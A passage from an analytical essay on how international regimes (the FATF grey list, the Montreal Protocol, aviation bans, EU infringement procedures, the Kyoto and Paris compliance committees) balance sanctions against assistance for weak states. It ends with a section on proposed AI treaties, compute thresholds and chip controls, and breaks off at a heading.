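The country then has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and can put the country on its grey list, formally the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Members decide by consensus whether to add or remove a country (Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, 2025). Before removing one, they send experts to check that the reforms are working. The FATF also has a separate blacklist of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and it asks all countries to take countermeasures against the first two (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)).

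The grey list carries no formal penalty, and the FATF doesn't ask banks to check customers from listed countries more closely. But banks fear fines for handling dirty money, so a New York bank that processes dollar payments for a bank in a listed country may ask for more documents, charge more or close the account.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed states, which she calls market enforcement. Listing also significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Passing a law is the response one would most expect from a weak state under pressure, because foreign experts can draft it and the legislature only has to vote once.

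Estimates of the financial damage from gray-listing vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, used machine learning and found a large fall in capital inflows, usually quoted as 7.6 percent of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) put the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. If that lasted all year, it would be the same share of annual GDP, at most about a third of the earlier figure.

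The two estimates partly measure different things. Banks may start to withdraw while an evaluation is still under way, and Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate what the formal listing adds. They found that inflows recovered by only 40 to 70 percent after a country left the list, probably because a bank that has closed an account is slow to reopen it. Several older studies they review found little or no effect from listing. Banks consult many other lists and can buy information on individual customers, so they may learn little from the FATF's warning. A government may still hurry to pass laws simply because it believes that listing will be expensive.

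If the recent estimate is about right, a listed country with a GDP of $20 billion loses inflows worth two percent of GDP, or $400 million a year. Lost inflows aren't the same as lost income, since some would have been loans, but hiring a few hundred investigators and bank supervisors would cost far less. A government that could fix the problem by hiring them would have a strong reason to do so. But, as in the earlier example, a heavier penalty doesn't help a government that can't afford their salaries.

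### Laws without results

The FATF's own evaluations show that laws have improved much more than results. By 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012 (FATF (2022)), but only 10 percent supervised banks and other businesses effectively. About half had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent applied such rules effectively. The FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach, which is a form of isomorphic mimicry.

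Low capacity can't be the whole explanation. Of the 120 countries evaluated, 97 percent got low or moderate marks for how well private firms prevent laundering, so most rich countries must have got such marks too. Capacity may better explain why some governments understand their own risks better than others. Over 80 percent of FATF members, which are mostly large economies, did well on this, compared with 19 percent of countries that belong only to its regional affiliates.

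### Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Haiti had followed at least some of the advice it received. According to a May 2009 report that Davis and Kingsbury cite, the country had added the 16 anti-money-laundering staff mentioned earlier. Eight months later, an earthquake destroyed most of the ministry buildings in the capital.

In June 2021 Haiti agreed to an action plan with the FATF and joined its grey list. Gunmen murdered Haiti's president the following month, and gangs later took over most of Port-au-Prince. The FATF's June *grey list* (2026) reports that all of Haiti's deadlines have passed and six items remain. One is to correct the rules on freezing the assets of people under sanctions. The other five mostly need trained staff who can work safely: supervising risky businesses outside banking, keeping reliable records of who owns companies, investigating launderers, tracing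 stolen money, and monitoring charities that terrorists might exploit.

The FATF recognised Haiti's efforts and security problems, only encouraged it to continue, and let it postpone a progress report in February 2026. But Haiti is still on the list, and a bank that sees its name there may not read the FATF's account of those efforts and problems. There is a case for keeping Haiti listed, because gangs need to move money and foreign banks should know about the risk. In five years, though, listing has produced little compliance beyond a completed assessment of the country's risks and some other partial progress.

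The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) did better. It agreed to its plan in October 2022 and left the grey list on 30 October 2026, despite a war in the east and an epidemic that threatened to delay the experts' visit. By June it had appointed supervisors for every type of business the rules cover and had given enough resources to its financial intelligence unit, which analyses suspicious payments. Even a very weak state can therefore finish a plan. The government's control of the capital, where most of the relevant offices are, may have helped.

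Leaving the list doesn't prove that laundering has fallen. The inspectors check that reforms have begun and are likely to last, and nobody has a reliable count of laundered money before and after. Lagarda and Verastegui also measure the effect on legitimate finance, not on crime.

Most African states on the FATF's grey list do get off it. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association counts 22 that were listed in the last round of evaluations, and 14 of them had left by February 2026. Algeria and Namibia followed in June, and the DRC and Côte d'Ivoire in October. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker 2026) describes the FATF as also putting Vietnam "on notice for dragging its feet" on reform at the October meeting. That is noticeably harsher than its treatment of Haiti, which suggests that the FATF informally distinguishes between states that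 can't comply and states that won't.

### Easier rules for the poorest states

In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for which countries to review first. It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose financial sector has assets above $10 billion, twice the earlier threshold. It won't prioritise a country on the UN's list of least developed countries unless members agree that the country poses a significant risk. Such a country may get two years instead of one to improve before a possible listing. The FATF (2024) expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations.

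Nobody can yet say whether it will. The FATF published the first two evaluations of the new round in December 2025, then adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF (2026)) and on Canada and Türkiye (FATF (2026)). None of those five is a poor country. Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq all joined the grey list in the first half of 2026, but their listings followed evaluations from 2024. The change also does not help Haiti, a least developed country that was already on the list.

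The new criteria seem sensible, because a country with a tiny financial sector can't launder much of the world's money. But if launderers learn that the FATF rarely reviews certain countries, some may move there, just as shipowners move to lax registries. The exception for significant risk is meant to deal with this, but it depends on members noticing the risk.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals about ten more years than rich countries to meet its early limits. The most important chemicals were CFCs, used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Rich countries had to stop using them by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010.

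Since 1991 a Multilateral Fund has paid the agreed extra cost of switching from chemicals such as CFCs. If a refrigerator factory needs $1.2 million of new equipment to work without CFCs, but would have spent $400,000 replacing old machines anyway, the extra cost is $800,000. Donors and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and neither group can approve spending without the other.

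The fund also pays for a small ozone office in almost every developing country. The office collects the data, runs import licensing and arranges training for customs officers and repair technicians. Much of the other money goes to factories and workshops, so a ministry needs only a few people to run the programme.

A state that breaks its limits goes before a committee of ten parties. It can report itself if it has made its best efforts and still can't comply, which makes honesty less risky. The committee and the state agree on a plan with yearly limits. A meeting of all the parties can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the state's treaty privileges, including its access to trade in the chemicals and to the fund.

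Bosnia and Herzegovina went through this process a few years after its war. The treaty limited it to about 24 tonnes of CFCs a year, but it used about 244 in 2002. The limit was based on its average use from 1995 to 1997, when the war had just ended, so it was probably far too low for a country that was rebuilding. In 2003 the parties approved a plan that allowed 167 tonnes in 2004, 102 in 2005, 33 in 2006, 3 in 2007 and none from 2008. Bosnia also promised to set import quotas and ban imports of equipment that used CFCs.

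The parties said they would treat Bosnia as a member in good standing, and that it would keep receiving help, as long as it followed the plan. If it didn't, they might ask exporting countries to stop supplying it with CFCs. By 2010, when the ban for developing countries took effect, Bosnia reported using none.

The threat to stop CFC exports to a country is unusually well suited to weak states, because a cutoff reduces the country's CFC use even if its customs service does nothing. An economic sanction works only if the government acts in response, which a weak state may be unable to do.

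The rest of the approach broke down in Somalia, which joined in 2001 without an effective national government. In 2002 and 2003 it used more halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, than it was allowed, and the parties asked it for a plan. But the government still didn't control most of the country, and the UN agencies that carry out the fund's projects could hardly work there. Bosnia's government was weak and divided, but foreign experts could travel there and its customs officers could stop trucks.

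### Why the ozone treaty is hard to copy

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. In recent years, at most a handful of parties have been in breach of their limits at any one time. Donors had paid the protocol's fund more than $4 billion by 2019 and agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. A total of $5 billion spread over 35 years and roughly 145 countries is about $1 million per country per year. China received by far the largest share, so most countries got much less.

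Some of this success had little to do with the fund. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them had profitable substitutes ready. Closing their factories cut off supply everywhere, so missed customs checks did less and less harm. Russia, for example, told the other parties in 1995 that it couldn't meet its deadline. Foreign donors later paid to close its seven remaining factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. Money laundering has no small set of sources that can be shut down in the same way.

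The treaty also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so a government that wanted to keep its refrigerators running had a reason to join even before anyone offered it money. Downs and colleagues also cite economists who point out that polluters were already willing to make many of the early cuts.

The compliance figures come mostly from governments' own reports. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2013, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. But China has plenty of capacity and had received a lot of help, so we can't learn much from the episode about weak states. It mainly shows that help doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, and that independent measurement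 is worth having.

### Aviation audits and bans

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well governments supervise their airlines. Auditors ask several hundred questions about laws, pilots' licences, aircraft inspections and other matters. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. The world average rose from about 61 percent around 2013 to almost 70 percent in the early 2020s.

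States do worst at employing enough qualified technical staff. An inspector who checks pilots usually has to be an experienced pilot, and airlines pay pilots far more than a poor government can. Passing an aviation law is easier, so here too states tend to have laws that their officials don't fully carry out.

ICAO can publish serious concerns but can't ground an airline, while the United States and the European Union can keep foreign airlines out. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the US aviation regulator began to assess the governments that supervise foreign airlines. If a government fails the assessment, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection but can't add any. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and often bans all the airlines that a country supervises.

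Indonesian aviation shows how sanctions can work. Two plane crashes in early 2007 killed more than 120 people. The United States downgraded the country's aviation safety rating that April, and the European Union banned all its airlines in July. Indonesia's ICAO score for safety oversight was still only about 45 percent in 2014, but it reached about 80 percent by 2017. The United States restored its full rating in 2016, and the last European bans ended in 2018. The ban gave Garuda, the powerful national airline, a reason to press the government for more inspectors, because it wanted its European routes back.

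Poorer countries have left the European list too, including Zambia in 2016 and Benin and Mozambique in 2017. But the first list, in 2006, banned all or nearly all the airlines of the DRC, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Swaziland, and of these countries, only Swaziland had left the list by mid-2025.

The ban probably puts little pressure on these four governments. Many of their airlines are small, fly old planes on domestic routes and would not have flown to Europe anyway, so L in the earlier condition for compliance is close to zero for these governments. The ban still protects passengers in Europe, which is its main purpose, but it does nothing for Congolese passengers on domestic flights.

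Nepal is another case where capacity is only part of the problem. The European Union banned Nepali airlines in 2013, when Nepal's ICAO score was below 50 percent. The score has since risen to about 70 percent, but the ban was still in place in mid-2025. One of the main obstacles is that a single authority both runs the airports and regulates safety. Governments have had bills to split the authority for years but haven't passed them. Drafting such a bill takes few officials, so the delay looks political.

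Assistance has grown alongside the bans. The European Union pays its safety agency to train inspectors in some of the countries whose airlines it bans, and ICAO supports regional bodies whose members share inspectors. Sharing makes sense for a country with ten aircraft, which needs an expert on each type for only a few weeks a year.

The audit scores are good evidence that supervision improved, but none of this shows directly that flying became safer, because accidents are too rare. Suppose a country has 20,000 flights a year and better supervision halves its accident rate from four per million flights to two. It would then have one accident every 25 years on average instead of one every 12.5, a change nobody could detect within a decade. Accident rates have also fallen in much of the world as aircraft have improved, including in countries that faced no ban, so a fall would not by itself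 show that better supervision was the cause.

### The record of assistance

Aid for building capacity has a mixed record outside these regimes. In 2008 the World Bank's evaluators reviewed its lending for public sector reform and found that most borrowers had improved how they managed public money. Fewer than half of those that tried to reform their civil service had improved it; hiring and promoting people on merit is harder to introduce than a new accounting system.

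Aid money often arrives late, as it did for Niger's customs service, or bypasses the government. The UN envoy's office for Haiti estimated that less than a tenth of what donors spent in Haiti in the three years after the earthquake passed through its government. Donors had good reasons to distrust the government's financial controls, but government offices that never handle aid have little chance to learn to manage it, so the next donor will find the same weak controls.

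Donors also choose what to pay for, and they may prefer work that protects their own countries, such as disease surveillance. It seems fair for foreigners to pay for an obligation that exists to protect them, but it becomes a problem when the work they fund takes officials away from something the country needs more.

Training is often wasted because the officials who receive it leave. A customs officer who learns English and international law can earn several times as much at an embassy, a UN mission or a private bank. If the officer leaves, the donor trains a replacement, who may leave too. Training ten officials a year builds a staff of 50 in five years if nobody leaves. If 30 percent leave each year, the staff stops growing at about 33, because by then about ten leave each year and ten arrive. Better pay would help more than another course, but donors are usually reluctant to pay government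 salaries because it is hard to stop.

Afghanistan shows why dependence on aid is a worry. By 2021 foreign aid covered about three-quarters of public spending. When the Taliban took power that August, donors froze funding for the programme that ran more than 2,000 clinics and hospitals. A month later, WHO said that fewer than one in five of these were fully working.

The ozone offices depend on foreign money too, and some have done so for three decades. This has worked because the sums are small and the donors have kept paying. The donors may be maintaining capacity rather than building capacity that would last without them. That can be good enough for a duty that mainly benefits other countries, but the donors have to accept that the payments may never end.

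Sanctions can also hinder assistance. Just Security reports that donors such as the World Bank may treat a whole grey-listed country as high-risk and slow or stop their payments, and gives an example from Cameroon. Security Council sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons similarly kept agencies of the ozone regime's fund from delivering equipment there.

### Pressure with and without help

The FATF comes closest to applying pressure without help, although its regional affiliates, the IMF and the World Bank do train officials. That pressure has probably produced many laws. There is much less evidence that it produces working institutions in weak states, and Haiti's experience suggests that it achieves very little when government staff can't safely go to work.

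None of these regimes gives help without pressure. Even the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund operates alongside trade bans and the threat of suspension, so the treaty does not prove that money alone is enough. The World Bank's reform projects are closer to pure help, but its loans also carry conditions.

Countries such as Bosnia, Indonesia and Zambia improved while facing sanctions and receiving assistance, which fits Tallberg's recommendation to combine them. But it is hard to know how much either contributed. Donors prefer to work where the government is cooperative and the roads are safe, and such countries might have improved with less help or less pressure. The ozone treaty's better results may also owe more to the task than to the method, because replacing a chemical is a one-time purchase, whereas investigating crime and inspecting aircraft never end.

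Comparing countries within a regime avoids some of this. Somalia and Haiti faced much the same rules as Bosnia and the DRC, and did much worse. A government's ability to send officials where the work has to happen seems to matter more than the mix of help and pressure, at least among states with the least capacity.

The FATF's new criteria may provide a better test of the effect of listing. Some least developed countries will soon get marks that would once have put them on the grey list, but many will stay off it. If they reform about as fast as similar countries did under the old rules, listing probably had less effect than the FATF supposed.

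## How should a regime choose between sanction and assistance?

A supervisory committee can usually see that a report is missing or that a country has exceeded its limit, but not why. If the government lacks the capacity to comply, punishing it achieves nothing and may leave it with even less to spend on complying. But sending money and trainers to a government that could comply and chooses not to rewards the breach, which may encourage other governments to breach their obligations too.

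### Mistakes in diagnosis

Imagine that 40 states are in breach of a treaty, and that 30 of them are unable to comply and 10 are unwilling. Assessors visit each state and recognise both kinds correctly 80 percent of the time. On average, they will get these results:

| | Really unable | Really unwilling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unable | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Labelled unwilling | 6 | 8 | 14 |

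The assessors are wrong about 2 of the 26 states they call unable (8 percent) and 6 of the 14 they call unwilling (43 percent). The second error rate is higher because unable states are much more common in this example, so even the few that are misjudged make up a large share of the states called unwilling.

With 20 unable states and 20 unwilling ones, only 20 percent of the accusations would be wrong. With 10 unable states and 30 unwilling ones, about 8 percent would be. Nobody has a good estimate of how many breaches come from incapacity, so a real regime doesn't know how often its accusations are wrong.

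If the regime sanctions all 14 accused states now, it punishes six that could not have complied. If it waits a year, the other eight, which are unwilling to comply, stay in breach for another year. Suppose that punishing a state that is unable to comply does 10 units of harm. Punishing six does 60, so waiting is better as long as each unwilling state's extra year of breach does less than 7.5 units of harm to other countries.

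The effects of sanctions can be hard to reverse. Lagarda and Verastegui, for instance, found that capital inflows only partly recovered after countries left the FATF's grey list. This favours starting with a step that the regime can reverse, such as a warning, a plan with dates or a training mission.

Waiting also gives the regime time to collect more evidence. If equally accurate assessors use new evidence to reassess the 14 accused states, they will on average accuse 6.4 of the eight unwilling states and 1.2 of the six unable ones. About 16 percent of the accusations would be wrong, instead of 43 percent, although a few more unwilling states would escape accusation. If the assessors only reread the old documents, they will probably repeat their mistakes.

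The answer changes if a single breach could do grave harm. Suppose each state in breach has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that does its neighbours 10,000 units of harm. Waiting a year before sanctioning the eight unwilling states then causes 800 units of harm on average, far more than the 60 from six wrongful sanctions. But the 30 unable states cause an average of 3,000 units a year, and punishing them doesn't reduce the risk of disaster.

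The regime therefore needs a measure that removes the danger whatever its cause. Exporters can stop supplying a chemical, for example, or regulators can keep an unsafe airline out of their airports. The regime can then take longer to decide whether the government deserves help or a penalty.

### Offering help on terms

A regime can also learn about a state by offering it money and training in return for inspections, an action plan and steps with deadlines. Economists call this screening, which means designing an offer that different kinds of people will answer differently. A government that wants to comply loses little by accepting, but one that profits from its breach risks losing the profit.

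Suppose assistance is worth 4 to a state, and its terms impose a burden of 1 in staff time and embarrassment. A state that is unable to comply gains 3 by accepting. If an unwilling state gains 10 from its breach and inspectors are certain to end the breach, accepting would leave it 7 worse off, so it refuses. But if the inspectors have only a 20 percent chance of ending the breach, its expected loss from inspection is only 2, so it gains 1 overall and accepts.

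Paying in stages makes this harder. Suppose the regime splits the help into four equal payments and makes each later payment only after the state finishes the previous step. An unwilling state that takes the first payment and does nothing gets 1, which is less than the 3 it expects to lose from the terms and inspections. An unable state that finishes every step still gains 3. But the first payment must be large enough for a poor state to start work.

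European Union enlargement was conditional assistance on a very large scale. Candidates received aid but had to adopt EU law before they could join. Sedelmeier (2009) notes that standard theories predicted serious compliance problems among the countries that joined in 2004, partly because they had no say in writing the rules. He calls it puzzling that they complied better than predicted. Their record suggests that compliance can outlast the conditions that produced it, although few regimes can offer anything as valuable as EU membership.

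Screening states by how they respond to offers of help has several weaknesses. A government may refuse inspectors because it wants to protect military secrets or because its voters resent foreign officials, so refusal doesn't prove bad faith. The weakest states may be unable to reply, just as most of the WTO's least developed members missed the deadline for saying what customs help they needed. Rich states don't need the money, so their refusals reveal little about their intentions. Norway would presumably have declined help with its nitrogen oxide emissions whether or not it intended to cut them.

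The choice is harder when a state is both unable and unwilling to comply. Such states may be common, since Börzel, Hofmann and Sprungk (2004) found that single-cause explanations of noncompliance had clear limits even within the EU. Such a state might accept training because one ministry wants it, then do nothing because the president objects. If it refuses help and a sanction later persuades it to comply, it will still need that help, so a regime should keep its offer of assistance open after imposing a sanction.

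### The European Union's ladder

The EU has an unusually well-developed procedure for moving from help to punishment, which Tallberg calls a "management-enforcement ladder" in *Paths to Compliance*. EU funds help members adjust to new rules, new members can negotiate extra time, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidance on unclear laws. The Commission also looks for breaches and receives complaints from citizens and companies.

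When the European Commission suspects a breach, it talks to the government informally, which clears up many misunderstandings. If that doesn't settle the matter, it sends a letter of formal notice, then a legal opinion, and then takes the government to the European Court of Justice. A government that ignores the judgment faces the same stages again and can be fined at the end. People can also sue their own government in national courts and claim compensation.

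Most cases end before they reach the Court. From 1978 to 2000, the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to the 12 members that Tallberg counts. About 38 percent of these cases led to a legal opinion, and 11 percent went to the Court. Italy let 20 percent of its cases go that far, compared with less than 3 percent for Denmark. The Commission first proposed fines in 1997 and had done so in 21 cases by the end of 2000. The Court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

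The same steps can deal with very different causes of noncompliance. Finland was late in carrying out EU laws because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass some laws of their own. Once the government found a way to handle this, new proceedings against Finland fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Spain refused to carry out air pollution laws because it would have had to make costly changes to rebuild its system.

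Tallberg argues that help and penalties work best together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Guidance and talks remove breaches that nobody intended, so the European Commission needs penalties only for the rest. But before the Commission could ask for fines, it could respond to an ignored judgment only by suing again, and ignored judgments accumulated. France settled one case under the threat of a fine, 11 years after the judgment. Tallberg sees a similar pattern in the ozone regime, where Russia's more persistent failures ended only after others threatened penalties. Research he cites on environmental treaties found that withdrawing help was an especially effective sanction, so a regime that provides assistance can also use its withdrawal as a penalty.

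The large numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Most EU proceedings concern late or incorrect legislation, which is easier to fix than what officials do in practice. Börzel warned in 2001 that no data measured the actual level of noncompliance in the EU, and that people often misread the Commission's statistics. *Law and Order in the European Union*, a study of violations from 1978 to 2002, found that neither the management nor the enforcement theory could explain why some members had more of them. It pointed instead to governments' independence from their parliaments. That disagreement is about what causes breaches, though, so the ladder could still work.

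Other regimes would also struggle to copy the EU, because few have a body like the Commission, which can prosecute a member without asking the others. Governments rarely sue each other, for fear of retaliation. In Tallberg's figures, WTO members started about 30 disputes a year, while the Commission opened more than 800 proceedings.

Fines don't persuade every government. In June 2024 the EU Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a judgment on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds.

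### Kyoto's two branches

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee had a facilitative branch to help countries and an enforcement branch, which worked more like a court, to punish them. Under the procedures published by the UNFCCC (2005), the committee's purpose was to "facilitate, promote and enforce" compliance. Climate Action Network (2021) describes the facilitative branch as open to all parties and as an early warning system for rich countries that might miss their emissions targets.

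The penalties were mostly fixed in advance. A country that exceeded its target had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne of excess. It also had to write a plan and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime. A country without a reliable system for measuring its emissions could not take part in emissions trading at all.

UNFCCC (2008), the committee's report for that year, includes enforcement decisions on Greece and Canada. Greece's measurement system had broken down when one technical team replaced another, so the enforcement branch suspended Greece from trading. Greece repaired the system and regained its rights within seven months. This was a failure of capacity, but the penalty seems to have helped, probably because Greece could afford to hire the people it needed. Canada was late in setting up its registry of allowances, and the branch dropped the case once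 the registry was running.

Canada's larger problem was its target of cutting its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 percent below the 1990 level. Its emissions were far above that level. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the protocol, saying that staying would require it to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the enforcement branch could rule on whether Canada had met its target.

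Canada could have paid to meet its Kyoto Protocol target, so it was mainly unwilling rather than unable to comply. The protocol's penalty deducted 1.3 tonnes from a country's next emissions allowance for every tonne over its target, so it could bind only a country that stayed in the protocol and accepted another target. A heavier penalty would have given Canada even more reason to leave.

The facilitative branch was less active. By its own account, it had taken no action or decision under some of its specific functions by 2017 (UNFCCC, 2017). Both branches finished their remaining work in September 2025 and planned no further meetings (UNFCCC, *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms*, 2025).

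### The Paris committee

The founding rules of the Paris Agreement's compliance committee, published by the UNFCCC, describe it as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and forbid it from imposing penalties or sanctions.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee faced its first large test in 2025. All parties had to submit a new climate plan by 10 February, and most had to report on their emissions and progress by the end of 2024. In April the committee found that 171 parties had not submitted a plan and 37 had not sent everything required in their reports. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) lists the reasons governments gave, which included a lack of money, data and staff, slow approval at home, and armed conflict.

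The chair of the least developed countries group told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that many poorer countries lacked the money and expertise to write national climate plans. But a late plan was poor evidence of incapacity, because the EU, China, India and most other members of the G20 had still not submitted theirs in early October 2025, according to E3G's *NDCs*.

The committee wrote to the late parties, sent reminders, held video consultations with four of them and prepared a guide to sources of help. It had no power to extend the deadlines. The number of plans rose as follows:

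| Date | Parties with a new plan | Parties without one |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 24 | 171 |
| July 2025 | 32 | 163 |
| October 2025 | 65 | 130 |
| March 2026 | 139 | 55 |
| July 2026 | 149 | 45 |

Reporting improved too. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) counts 14 parties that still owed mandatory reports in July. The number of new plans had reached 167 by 18 November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments failed to agree on at that month's climate summit.

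C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026) credits the committee's approach with a significant rise in compliance. That is possible, but the largest jump came between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the Belém summit, where many governments would have wanted to announce a plan even if the committee had never written to them.

The letters helped to distinguish late parties that were unwilling from those that were unable. In October 2025, more than 45 had told the committee nothing. By July 2026, some had replied or submitted their documents, but 12 had still not answered any letter. Answering takes little capacity, so silence is some evidence of unwillingness, although a government at war may have nobody available to reply. The committee invited the 12 to a consultation in September. Its members disagreed about whether to name them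 publicly, which is one of the few kinds of pressure it can apply.

This approach suits duties to submit documents, where a few months' delay does limited harm, but it would be much riskier for a duty whose breach could cause a disaster.

### Problems with gradual escalation

An unwilling government can exploit a slow procedure. If a breach earns it 10 units a year and the regime takes three years to impose a fine, the government can comply just before the fine, keep 30 units and pay nothing. The EU figures show governments complying at every stage of the procedure, which could mean that the Commission persuaded them or that they waited as long as they safely could. A lump-sum fine for the past breach makes waiting less attractive, which is why the Court has combined lump sums with daily fines since 2005. But a lump sum also penalises a state that was trying to comply, so its size should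 depend on what the state did with the time and any help it received.

Governments may also doubt that the regime will reach the last step. In the earlier example, certain and immediate punishment deterred violations worth up to 20. Suppose the regime must take four steps to impose that punishment, and has a 70 percent chance of taking each one while the breach continues. The chance of punishment is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, so the threat deters only violations worth up to 4.8. If the steps also delay the punishment by three periods, that threshold falls to about 2.5.

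Discretion can favour powerful states. In November 2003 the Commission recommended taking the next step against France and Germany, which had broken the EU's limit on budget deficits, but the EU's finance ministers declined. Sanctions on a small, poor country usually harm other governments much less than sanctions on a large trading partner. A regime that escalates mainly when other governments have little to lose will tend to punish the states most likely to be unable to comply.

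### Automatic consequences

Some regimes try to avoid these problems by fixing in advance a consequence that takes effect unless someone stops it. This makes the threat quicker and more believable, but an automatic rule doesn't distinguish the 30 unable states from the 10 unwilling ones. Such a rule works better when the consequence protects other countries or does little harm to an unable state than when it cuts a poor government's revenue.

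Officials can also avoid triggering an automatic rule. Since 2011, when the European Commission recommends fining a euro country for its deficit, the fine takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. In 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal.

Under the UN Charter, a country that owes two full years of contributions automatically loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the country failed to pay because of conditions beyond its control. The rule can put pressure on powerful members. In 1999 the United States, which was far behind on its dues, paid enough to keep its vote. Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia have kept their votes for years under the exception for inability to pay.

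Under this rule, the state must show that it can't pay. Iran lost its vote in January 2022 and blamed American sanctions for blocking its payments. South Korea then paid about $18 million of Iran's dues from Iranian funds frozen in Korean banks, and Iran got its vote back the same month.

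## What would a treaty on advanced computing ask of states, and which could do it?

Most of the breaches described so far did limited harm outside the country responsible. Some researchers think that a mistake in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger everyone, wherever it happened, and they have drafted treaties to prevent such a mistake. Under these drafts, nearly every government would have duties, including many that have never regulated AI and host hardly any of the hardware.

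*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is the strictest and most detailed draft. It would halt work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until someone can show how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that continuing without such a halt could plausibly end in human extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, but the draft is useful here because it specifies what each government would have to do, often down to the number of days.

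### Why chips are the proposed point of control

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and the processing power such chips supply is called compute.

Governments can control chips more easily than they can stop people from copying software or ideas, because chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia,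 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city.

Most proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of computation or hardware above which a treaty duty applies. They usually count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations, that go into training a model. The time a training run takes is

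days = F/(N × s × 86,400)

where F is the number of operations, N is the number of chips, s is how many useful operations each chip performs per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. In MIRI's calculations s is about 10¹⁵ for an H100. Sixteen of these chips would then need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Ten thousand chips could perform 10²⁴ in a little over a day.

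MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found other proposals with thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. By MIRI's arithmetic, 16 chips would reach the lowest of these in about 18 hours and the highest in 20 years. The threshold therefore largely determines how many countries have anything to regulate. Most would have nothing at 10²⁵, but at 10²¹ a government would have to supervise even a university with a few servers.

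A threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because the amount of computation doesn't determine what a model can do. Methods also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 next year and about 40 in five years. A treaty that initially concerned a few countries with huge data centres would eventually concern almost every country. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would restrict research into better training methods and chips, so governments would have to supervise researchers as well.

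### The law that already exists

No treaty in force limits compute. The closest thing to a binding worldwide agreement on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024 to countries in and outside Europe. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and did not have them by mid-2025.

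The convention lets parties take lighter or heavier measures depending on how severe and how likely the harm from an AI system is, but it makes no adjustment for a state's capacity. Two governments that use the same risky system to decide who gets welfare payments owe the same precautions, even if one has a hundred times as many officials. Each party must also give its oversight bodies the expertise and resources they need, and report to the other parties within two years of joining. The convention doesn't cover national defence.

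The European Union's AI Act binds its 27 members and uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on the developer. The European Commission supervises these developers itself, so small members such as Malta and Latvia don't each need specialists who can assess the world's most advanced models. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI.

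### What the drafts require

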